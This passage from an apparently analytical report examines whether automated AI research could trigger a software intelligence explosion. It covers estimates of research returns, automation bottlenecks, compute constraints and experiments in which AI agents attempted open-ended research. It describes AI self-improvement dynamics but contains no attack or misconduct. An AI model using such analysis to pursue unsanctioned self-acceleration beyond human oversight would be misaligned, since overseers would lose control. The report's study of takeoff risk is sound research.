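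Erdil and colleagues found, however, that these data hardly show whether research effort affects productivity. Both series rose so steadily together that 67 years of data carry about as much information on λ and β as three independent observations would. A standard test could not rule out a λ of zero. The low r is believable only if one already accepts that this measure of effort drives productivity. Bloom and colleagues also measured effort in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people. Chan and colleagues point out that when the stock of chips is fixed, the relevant r covers only labour and is lower than an r for all inputs.

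Computer chess offers much better data. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has a public record of its playing strength and of the tests its developers run on proposed changes. Erdil and colleagues used the known effect of extra computing time on a program's rating to convert 255 measurements of strength into efficiency. They measured effort by the number of tests per day. They fitted a version of the Jones model that allows for random jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a neural network. Their estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be a little above 1. The test count measures experiments rather than researchers, so it is an imperfect guide to what more AI labour would achieve.

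The simple division also overestimates r for Stockfish. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, which would give an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. The division works when effort and efficiency are both growing steadily. A young project can improve quickly even when effort hardly grows, because easy gains remain, so the division overstates its returns.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over a decade or two, or even less. They measured effort by counting the different authors who published on each subject. Because they had so little data, they used Bayesian inference, which starts with a broad range of plausible values (the prior) and narrows it using the evidence.

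| Field and period | Efficiency doubled every | Central r (90 per cent interval) | Central λ (90 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | 1.4 (0.3 to 6.0) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) | 1.5 (0.3 to 6.7) |
| Solvers for logic problems, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) | 2.1 (0.4 to 11.3) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) | 1.3 (0.2 to 5.8) |

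Some of these growth rates are very rough. The two-year doubling for logic solvers assumes that hardware doubles every two years, following Moore's law, and relies on a finding that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. The figure for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, measures how much practice a system needs rather than how much compute.

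Anson Ho, one of the three researchers behind these estimates, and Parker Whitfill made new ones in 2025 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, again using publication records for research effort and a single average growth rate for efficiency. Their central values of r, which Chan and colleagues adopt as the main evidence, lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. Only the interval for language models, the most relevant field, is entirely above 1, and even that interval assumes that the Jones model is correct and that publication records track research effort.

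Forethought reaches a higher figure, but largely from the same evidence. Its estimates for five of the six fields it lists come from Erdil and colleagues. For the sixth, algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. The result is an r of about 4, which they advise taking with "an especially large grain of salt". They then raise their overall estimate to account for improvements that these studies leave out. Better ways of adapting and using a finished model might double r, and new abilities, as opposed to more efficient versions of old ones, might double it again. Their best guess is 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of chips stops growing. Both adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and the final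 range leaves open whether progress would accelerate.

Another approach measures effort inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency, staff and experimental compute each roughly triple every year, so output and input grow at the same rate and r is about 1. This approach includes the companies' staff and chips, which author counts miss. But it relies on the same simple division that gave an answer almost three times too high for Stockfish, and nobody outside the companies knows how they split their research spending.

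### Why λ comes out above 1

The λ of 1.40 in the 17-month example means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. That conflicts with the idea that researchers duplicate each other's work. The data do not show that large groups achieve more per person, although they could if specialists helped one another.

The high λ comes from the estimation method. When effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, the data determine the ratio of λ to β but not their separate values. A λ of 0.7 with a β of 0.5 fits such data as well as a λ of 1.4 with a β of 1. To choose between them, Erdil and colleagues had to rely on their prior, which allowed any positive value, treated λ and β alike and had a median of 1 for each. If the data then imply a ratio above 1, a natural result is a higher λ, a lower β or both. The logic solvers, which have the highest r in the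 table, also have the highest λ. For computer vision, the 90 per cent interval for λ still runs from 0.3 to 6.0 after the update. Stockfish, with hundreds of measurements and an effort series that did not simply rise in step with efficiency, has an estimated λ of 0.39, much closer to what economists would expect.

Only r determines whether growth accelerates, but λ strongly affects how fast it does, because the growth rate rises with A to the power λ−β. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses an r of 1.25 for software, with λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, each later doubling would take about 95 per cent as long as the one before, and progress would reach ten times its original pace after more than six years. With the same r but a λ of 1.40, reaching that pace would take less than two years.

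The 17-month figure therefore depends on a number that the data barely constrain. If AI researchers duplicate each other's work as often as human researchers do, an r of 1.39 would still mean acceleration, but over years rather than months, perhaps too slowly to count as an intelligence explosion.

### What could make the estimates too high or too low

The most serious reason to expect a lower r is that compute grew along with the research workforce. Some of the progress that these studies attribute to researchers may have come from more chips for experiments, and some algorithms help only at large scale. Forethought adds that each increase in scale may have made new, easy improvements available, which researchers would not get with a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues likewise expect this confounding to bias historical estimates upwards.

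Counting authors can bias r in either direction. Language models, for example, benefit from techniques that computer vision researchers invented, so a count of language researchers misses part of the effort. This biases r only if the missing part grew at a different rate. If efficiency doubled four times while the number of specialists doubled three times, r appears to be 1.33. If the wider group that produced the gains doubled only twice, r was 2. Erdil and colleagues note that when a field is new, a narrow count often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a small base, so narrow counts tend to make r too low. The same happens if newcomers to a fast-growing field are less productive than existing researchers, because effort then grew less than the number of authors.

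People also tend to move into fields that look promising, so progress may attract researchers as well as result from their work. A simple comparison of how fast progress and the number of researchers grow cannot separate cause from effect. Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for this, even for Stockfish, and say it could bias the results up or down.

Another problem is that the estimates measure training efficiency, while the feedback loop depends on research labour. Suppose that E is proportional to A to the power c, instead of to A itself. The growth rate then depends on A to the power cλ−β, and progress accelerates only if c × r is above 1. With r at 1.39, c has to be above 0.72, so each doubling of training efficiency must raise effective research labour by at least 65 per cent. Nobody knows whether it would. Many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one exceptional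 researcher, as Chan and colleagues note, so a gain in ability could be worth more than the same gain in numbers. But the abilities that training improves most might be less important for research.

Most studies also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as further training on specific skills or better software for using tools. If these gains grew faster than the effort behind them, the true r is higher than the estimates. It could also be higher if research that needs little compute became more important.

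Finally, the Jones model may not hold at such speeds. Economists have tested it mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, while an intelligence explosion would involve growth many times faster. Taken literally, the formula allows infinitely many researchers to make infinite progress instantly, but some research steps have to wait for earlier ones. This problem bears more directly on the speed of a takeoff than on the estimate of r, but it makes calculations less reliable when they multiply the workforce by thousands.

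These errors do not all point in the same direction, and no study has measured their size. An r above 1 is plausible for AI software, and the best evidence for it comes from language models. But the case for this is clearly weaker when the stock of chips stays fixed, as it would in a software-only explosion.

### When only part of the gain returns

The Jones calculation assumes full automation. For the period before that, Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by two more elasticities, which measure how strongly AI capabilities respond to better algorithms and how strongly research effort responds to better AI capabilities. Progress accelerates on its own if the product is above 1. Under full automation, the two added elasticities multiply to 1, so the product is just r. If a 1 per cent gain in algorithms raised research effort by only 0.3 per cent, because humans still did most of the work,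 r would have to be above 3.3 for progress to accelerate on its own. A rough calibration with company data suggests that the product is still below 1 but rising.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the condition as a reproduction number, comparable to the number of new neutrons per neutron in Yudkowsky's reactor example. An improvement in AI research amplifies itself if it leads to more than enough further research productivity to make up for the easier ideas it has used up. Burtsev's formula is

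R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI capability could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, integration and release into the next system, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the growth model above holds, AI does all the research, and no benefit is lost, then a equals λ, σ equals β, and R equals r. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, R would fall below 1 if less than about 72 per cent of the potential benefit reached the next system. A company could therefore have excellent AI researchers and still fail to sustain an acceleration, for instance because its staff could not check the results fast enough.

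In Burtsev's basic model, adding human researchers or money speeds up progress without changing R, so rapid progress is not evidence that AI has begun to amplify its own improvement. R could also rise above 1 while progress looked ordinary, because a small gain takes time to multiply. Each trip round the loop multiplies the effect of an improvement by at most R, however fast the research goes, so acceleration stays slow if there are long delays between one AI system and the next.

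R can also fall as AI nears the limits of a particular approach. In Burtsev's example, progress gets harder in inverse proportion to the room left for improvement, so using half of that room halves R if nothing else changes. A loop that started with R at 1.39 would stop amplifying itself after using about 28 per cent of the room. A new approach could then create more room and start another acceleration.

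Progress that would fade within each company can still compound across several. Suppose two similar companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's published research, tools or departing staff. Neither would sustain an acceleration alone, but the combined figure is 1.1, so improvements that pass back and forth would grow. This fits Hanson's view that progress depends on many groups sharing ideas, while still allowing the acceleration that his critics expect. Researchers who measure only one company could therefore miss an acceleration already under way across the industry.

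## Research tasks that resist automation

Until AI can do all of AI research, the work that still needs people limits the gain from automating the rest. Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, and AI learns to do 95 hours of that work. Even if AI does its part instantly, the project still takes five hours, so the speedup is at most 20 times. If AI does its part ten times faster than people did, the project takes 14.5 hours, a speedup of about 6.9 times.

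Under Amdahl's law, the maximum speed-up from automation is 1 divided by the share of the work left to people. Automating half of the work can at most double the pace, automating 90 per cent can raise it at most tenfold, and automating 99 per cent can raise it at most 100-fold. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, and a company could hand most of its research to AI without a dramatic change in pace. Reassigning staff leads to the same limit. If five people out of 100 used to do the work that AI cannot do, and all 100 now do it, that work goes 20 times faster.

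*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. In its model, production requires many tasks, and machines can do a growing share of them. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, so doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another. As machines make the automated tasks cheap, spending moves to the tasks that people still do, and those tasks come to determine the pace of growth. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who noticed that a string quartet needs as many musicians as it did in Beethoven's time, so it becomes more expensive as productivity rises elsewhere.

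The limit can rise as the human share of the work falls. If that share drops from 5 per cent to 2.5, the maximum speed-up rises from 20 times to 40, and another halving raises it to 80. Aghion, Jones and Jones found that an economy could grow steadily if machines took over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, even though some tasks would always be left. They emphasised full automation as a route to explosive growth, but later work on AI research suggests that an explosion might not need it, provided the human share shrinks fast enough.

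### Two conditions for an explosion

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the task model to AI research, holding the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed. The Jones growth model measures all research effort on one scale, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a much better one.

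Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Capability, written α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of useful work that AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. With a fixed stock of chips, better efficiency means a larger AI workforce. Doing a task better also counts as efficiency, on the assumption that quality and quantity can replace each other within a task.

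If L is the number of human researchers and X is the size of the AI workforce, measured in equivalent researchers, total research effort R has two upper limits:

R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

The second limit is the most that research could achieve with an unlimited AI workforce. If σ is zero, so that extra work on one task cannot make up for a shortage of another, automating 95 per cent of tasks raises the limit to 20 times the human effort. Tadepalli's main calculation uses a σ of 0.61, the value in *GATE*, the economic model of automation, which raises the limit at 95 per cent automation to about 2,200 times the human effort. The familiar 20-fold limit is therefore the strictest case, and even modest substitution between tasks makes the limit much higher.

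With σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's formula gives the research effort below, where 1 is the effort of the human staff alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI workforce equal to the human staff | AI workforce 1,000 times the human staff |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 | 5.8 |
| 95 per cent | 2 | 515 |

A huge AI workforce helps little when people still have to do half of the research tasks. Extending AI to more tasks also helps little if the workforce is small, because the same AIs are spread over more work.

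Whether growth accelerates also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli therefore calculates two returns to research, both comparable to r in the Jones model:

efficiency return = λη / β

capability return = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Here η is the percentage rise in efficiency when the general level of AI technology rises by 1 per cent, and μ is the corresponding percentage fall in the share of tasks left to people. The exponents λ and β have the same roles as before. An explosion happens only if both returns are above 1, meaning that the AI workforce and the limit set by human tasks both more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles. Some tasks always need people in this model, but their share can shrink fast enough that they never stop the acceleration.

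Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return partly from the compute needed to run models that reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. That compute fell about 3.2-fold a year. Combining this with three estimates of training efficiency gives a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew almost as fast, at about 2.4-fold a year, so the efficiency return is only 1.07.

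The share of tasks that AI can do is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses task length instead, assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. Based on human completion times for METR's set of 96 tasks, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60 per cent of the remaining work. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software rather than compute. The resulting capability return is 3.45. Even with σ at zero it would be about 1.35, so the limit could rise fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research.

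These inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations from their plausible ranges. In 49 per cent of draws, both returns were above 1, producing an explosion. Only the efficiency return fell short in 37 per cent, only the capability return in 7 per cent, and both in the remaining 7 per cent. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges were chosen to cover published evidence that is noisy and largely historical.

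Efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while the other five inputs together account for 24 per cent. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. One of the four efficiency estimates, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, is just 9 per cent a year. The main estimate is so close to the threshold that lowering the efficiency return by about 6 per cent would prevent an explosion in the model.

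Tadepalli concludes that efficiency is the more likely obstacle because it had the lower return in 80 per cent of draws. This conclusion assumes that research tasks are hard to automate because of their length. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much of research lacks. If AI fails at some research tasks for reasons other than length, a longer time horizon will not be enough to automate them, and the true capability return could be far below 3.45.

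### Growth spurts

AI may also improve some parts of model training much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which training requires two processes, and the compute costs of the two add up:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two processes, and AI helps improve only A2. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of compute, 10 for the first process and 90 for the second. The table shows what happens as AI repeatedly halves the compute needed for the second process.

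| Halvings so far | Total compute needed | Overall efficiency | Gain from the latest halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | |
| 1 | 55 | 1.8 | 82 per cent |
| 2 | 32.5 | 3.1 | 69 per cent |
| 3 | 21.3 | 4.7 | 53 per cent |
| 4 | 15.6 | 6.4 | 36 per cent |
| 5 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 22 per cent |
| 6 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 12 per cent |

If each halving took much less time than the one before, overall progress could accelerate for the first few rounds. But unless AI also began to improve the first process, that process would still need its ten units, so efficiency could rise no more than tenfold and the acceleration would stall. An observer who saw only the first two or three rounds could easily mistake them for the start of a larger acceleration.

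A spurt can also end because a process reaches a natural limit. For example, if the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip already achieve half of the chip's possible speed, AI can at most double their speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as when engineers make a finished model run faster. They expect smaller gains in designing new kinds of model, where checking takes far more.

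### What happened when agents tried open-ended research

In most tests of AI research ability, an AI system tries to improve a fixed score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect differences between new and old data that matter for a model that makes predictions from tables.

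An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for running the model, a separate budget for chips and full access to the web. The researchers' findings were not online, so the agent could not look them up. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's results as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

The reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although the researchers had to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled the authors' early approaches.

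The agents went wrong after those first ideas ran into trouble. They rejected promising hypotheses after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and they responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started again with a different approach, though both finished with more than half of their budget for running the model unspent.

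Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. The model made many of the same mistakes, except that it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, so the failures were not specific to one model or one piece of software. But two research questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The core team includes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, and the paper discloses that some members are known for thinking imminent runaway self-improvement unlikely. The team could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

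### Research taste

Researchers often call the ability to choose good problems and methods "research taste". *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested one part of it, the ability to judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals and uses only judgements that researchers had marked as strongly confident. The scores in each pair differ by at least two points.

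Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model, agreed with the researchers' preference in 60 per cent of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree in 77 per cent, while random guessing would give 50. Each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. Almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

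The human score depends heavily on how Baig and colleagues chose the pairs of proposals. Researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before any discussion. After discussion, agreement rose to 68 per cent for confident judgements, and it reached 77 per cent only after the team removed the closer calls. The models made their choices without discussion. No one knows whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research. If human researchers are only slightly better than chance at choosing between most proposals, leaving those choices to AI might not slow progress much.

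Other tests of taste give very different results. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, cite analyses finding that AI is already better than human experts at directing its own research, and that this ability has doubled about every three months since late 2025. In their own test, the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. At least in political science, AI seems better at planning research on a given question than at finding the question.

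In contrast, *IdeaTaste* (2026) found that language models could identify the directions a field was pursuing but rarely arrived at the concrete approaches its researchers used. It compared more than 90,000 proposals by six models with papers that researchers in four fields published in 2026. This comparison could penalise a good idea that no human had thought of. In a blind review, however, experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas matched no human paper. These tests cover different fields and define success differently, so they do not show that AI consistently lacks any one skill.

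### Work that nobody has specified

Narayanan and Kapoor give a more general reason to expect people to remain a bottleneck. AI does best when someone has specified a task and a way to check the result. Much research work comes earlier, when people decide what to aim for and what evidence would settle a question, or realise they have been asking the wrong question. So AI could automate every task a company has listed, and people would still have to decide which tasks to list.

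*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) predicts that specifying tasks and supervising AI will take up more of people's jobs. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) similarly argues that in AI safety, AI can take over work that consists of raising a number, but people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising and interpret surprising results.

Automation can add to this work. If AI leaves people five hours of a 100-hour project, but instructing the AI and checking its results takes another five, the maximum speed-up falls from 20 times to 10 times. AI can also be far from replacing a whole employee in ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

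People who expect faster automation reply that AI keeps taking over tasks that used to resist it. Before the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents resolved almost all of their errors. They also received only a broad research question and worked out the engineering tasks themselves, so AI can already specify some of the work that people once had to specify.

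AI might also learn to judge open-ended research if companies could train it on reliable verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues note that the AI reviewers in their experiment found many of the faults that human experts later criticised. If such reviewers can tell good research from bad, a company could use their verdicts to train better research agents. But both papers were bad, so the reviewers might have rejected good ones too.

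How much the disagreement matters for takeoff depends mainly on how much of the research work it concerns. Fitting a year of progress into about five weeks requires research to go ten times faster. With σ at zero, that is impossible if more than 10 per cent of today's research effort must stay with people. The maximum speed-up is five times if the share is 20 per cent and 50 times if it is 2 per cent. In the latter case, people could remain the bottleneck throughout an intelligence explosion. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research and how much is improving well-defined scores. Tests that show only whether AI can do open-ended research do not measure those shares.

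A large AI workforce can also make up for poor judgement by testing more ideas. A team with excellent judgement might test only the three best ideas out of 100, while the AI workforce could test all 100. This is one reason to expect σ to be above zero and the limit on the speed-up to be higher. But testing all 100 would take about 33 times as many experiments, and each one needs compute.

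## Whether a shortage of compute for experiments would cap the gains

AI research is mostly experimental, because researchers can seldom tell from theory whether a change to a model will help. Suppose a company could run unlimited automated researchers but had no more chips for experiments than it has today. The automated researchers could choose better experiments, write faster code and stop hopeless runs early. After that, they would have to wait for chips. Because ideas get harder to find, each further gain would also take more experiments than the last, and progress would slow.

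A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between running automated researchers and running experiments. Tadepalli leaves experimental compute out of the task model, so the result that 49 per cent of draws produced an explosion does not account for this limit.

### A ceiling on the pace of research

Economists often describe a process that uses two inputs with a constant-elasticity formula:

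Y = (αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, and L is cognitive labour, the thinking that people and AI systems put into research. All three equal 1 today. The weight α, which Davidson sets at 0.5, measures how much progress currently depends on compute. The exponent ρ measures how well labour can replace compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1−ρ), so it is 1 when ρ is 0 and below 1 when ρ is negative.

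If compute (K) stays at 1 while AI labour (L) grows without limit, and ρ is negative, then L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the formula reduces to Y = α^(1/ρ). With α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.2, Y approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32, so research could never go more than 32 times as fast as today, however much AI labour the company added.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1,000,000 times | With unlimited labour |
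|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Small changes in ρ make a large difference to the possible speed-up. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if ρ is above about −0.3, and even at −0.2 it would require about 800 times today's labour.

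Different values of ρ give almost the same result until labour has grown a lot. Doubling the labour speeds up research by 41 per cent if ρ is 0, by 38 per cent if it is −0.4 and by 33 per cent if it is −1. Davidson notes that studies of ρ often cover only about a twofold range in the ratio of labour to capital, while an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands or more.

The ceiling also depends on α, the weight on compute, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill put at about two-thirds based on OpenAI's 2024 spending on research staff and research compute. With α at two-thirds and ρ at −0.2, the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6.

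*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) combines this formula with the Jones model to find out whether research would keep accelerating. If ρ is above 0, it would as long as r is above 1. If ρ is exactly 0, fixed compute weakens the effect of extra labour, so r has to be above 1/(1−α). That is 2 when α is 0.5 and 3 when α is two-thirds, and the central estimates of r for AI software, between 1.2 and 1.9, would be too low. If ρ is below 0, extra labour eventually stops helping, and progress can accelerate without end only if ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, since human researchers alone could then start an explosion. This last condition applies to the long run, however, and with ρ at −0.1, a thousand times as much labour would still speed up research 18-fold.

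### Why the ceiling might be high

Davidson cites economic estimates of ρ in other fields that range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap research at roughly 2 to 100 times today's pace. Epoch AI had used a study of American manufacturing, which put σ at 0.7 and so ρ at about −0.4, to argue that a software-only explosion would stall. Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide, because they have less to gain from smarter staff than AI research does. If ρ were −0.4, even trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make progress six times as fast as today's staff. Davidson finds any ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible, because such researchers could run smaller experiments, stop them earlier and come up with far better ideas. This is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could still maintain that the ceiling is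 low.

Economic data also mostly show what happens when a firm hires more workers, rather than smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times, which is already above the ceiling of 5.7 for a ρ of −0.4, although eight guesses are weak evidence.

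Another argument is that firms adapt. A factory that doubles its workforce may have nothing for the extra workers to do in the first year, but over decades it can find methods that suit its new mix of workers and machines. Estimates of ρ over longer periods do tend to be closer to 0. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might complete this adjustment in days or weeks. He credits the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with an extreme example, in which AI systems work through the arithmetic of a neural network in their own reasoning instead of running the experiment. This shows that labour can replace compute in principle, but it would not save any chips, because the AI systems run on chips too. The long-run estimates also come from economies in which the stock of machines kept growing, so they may not apply to a fixed stock of chips.

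Davidson's most direct argument is that if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so both inputs to research, labour and experiments, grow. The usual reply is that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and better algorithms do not provide more of those. If each experiment has to use 1 per cent as much compute as the company's largest run, a company with fixed chips can run the same number of experiments however efficient its algorithms become.

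Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. Training runs have also grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade. If those experiments were a tight bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, suspects that this argument overlooks how much small experiments have grown, which may have helped companies keep up their progress. An experiment on hundreds of advanced chips is small beside a frontier training run but very large by the standards of a few years earlier.

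Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. If so, a shortage of compute would hardly slow an explosion at first but could well stop it later. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

### Does the formula fit the past?

Greenblatt objects to the formula itself. Since 2012, compute for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude and labour in frontier research by three or four, so compute per researcher has risen at least 10,000-fold. If labour and compute were poor substitutes, researchers should have become the bottleneck long ago, and companies should have had little use for more chips. With ρ at −0.4, a 10,000-fold rise should have cut spending on compute relative to wages by a factor of about 40. Instead, companies have kept spending heavily on compute.

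An economist can answer by redefining K as the number of near-frontier experiments. By that measure, K has hardly grown and may have shrunk, because the size of training runs grew so quickly. Companies had to buy far more chips just to run the same number of experiments, which fits their spending.

This version still treats the present as a special moment. With ρ at −0.4, a tenfold cut in labour would make research about four times slower, while a tenfold increase would make it only 2.4 times faster. Chan and colleagues expect progress to slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower, and Greenblatt sees no reason for the returns to better researchers to run out just above the level of current staff. The economist replies that neither input is a hard bottleneck at present. Companies pay very high salaries for talent, and researchers keep asking for more chips. It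 would be strange to see both if one input were already so plentiful that more of it had no value.

### Two opposite answers from company data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to staff. If wages double relative to the price of compute and companies respond by more than doubling their compute per employee, σ is above 1, which means compute and staff are good substitutes; if compute per employee less than doubles, σ is below 1.

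Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when the input is research compute itself. At that value, a shortage of compute would not stop an explosion. When the input is instead the number of near-frontier experiments, measured as research compute divided by the compute the company uses for training, they estimate σ at −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model's σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more near-frontier experiments.

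The results are opposite because they depend on whether an experiment has to be frontier-sized. The price of a calculation fell relative to wages, and companies bought so many more calculations that compute looks like a substitute for staff. But training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which makes the experiments look indispensable.

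The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute at every company. They took this ratio from a report by The Information, a technology news site, about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same in all 27 observations, so the second estimate depends entirely on how staff numbers changed. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

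Even the ratio for that one year is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments used about nine times as much compute in 2024 as its final training runs, rather than a third as much. The sources may define training differently, since many training runs never produce a finished model. A constant error in the ratio would not bias either estimate of σ, but a change in the ratio over time could.

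The first estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu use another method, it falls from 2.58 to 0.89. That is just below the threshold of 1, though with α at 0.5 the ceiling would still be more than 300 times today's pace. The second estimate stays close to zero under most of their checks. They also note that if raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely. This somewhat favours the second version, but both could be wrong.

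Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. Experiments that use little compute may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and might learn to do it better. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if an experiment a thousandth the size of a frontier run is informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. This fixed advantage would not change whether an intelligence explosion occurs. To affect that, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that they could rely on ever smaller experiments.

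### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Small experiments are a poor guide if the most important algorithms work well only in large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether past progress came from such algorithms. They trained small language models, removed modern improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute each model then needed to predict text as well as before. Most of the improvements each saved less than half of the compute.

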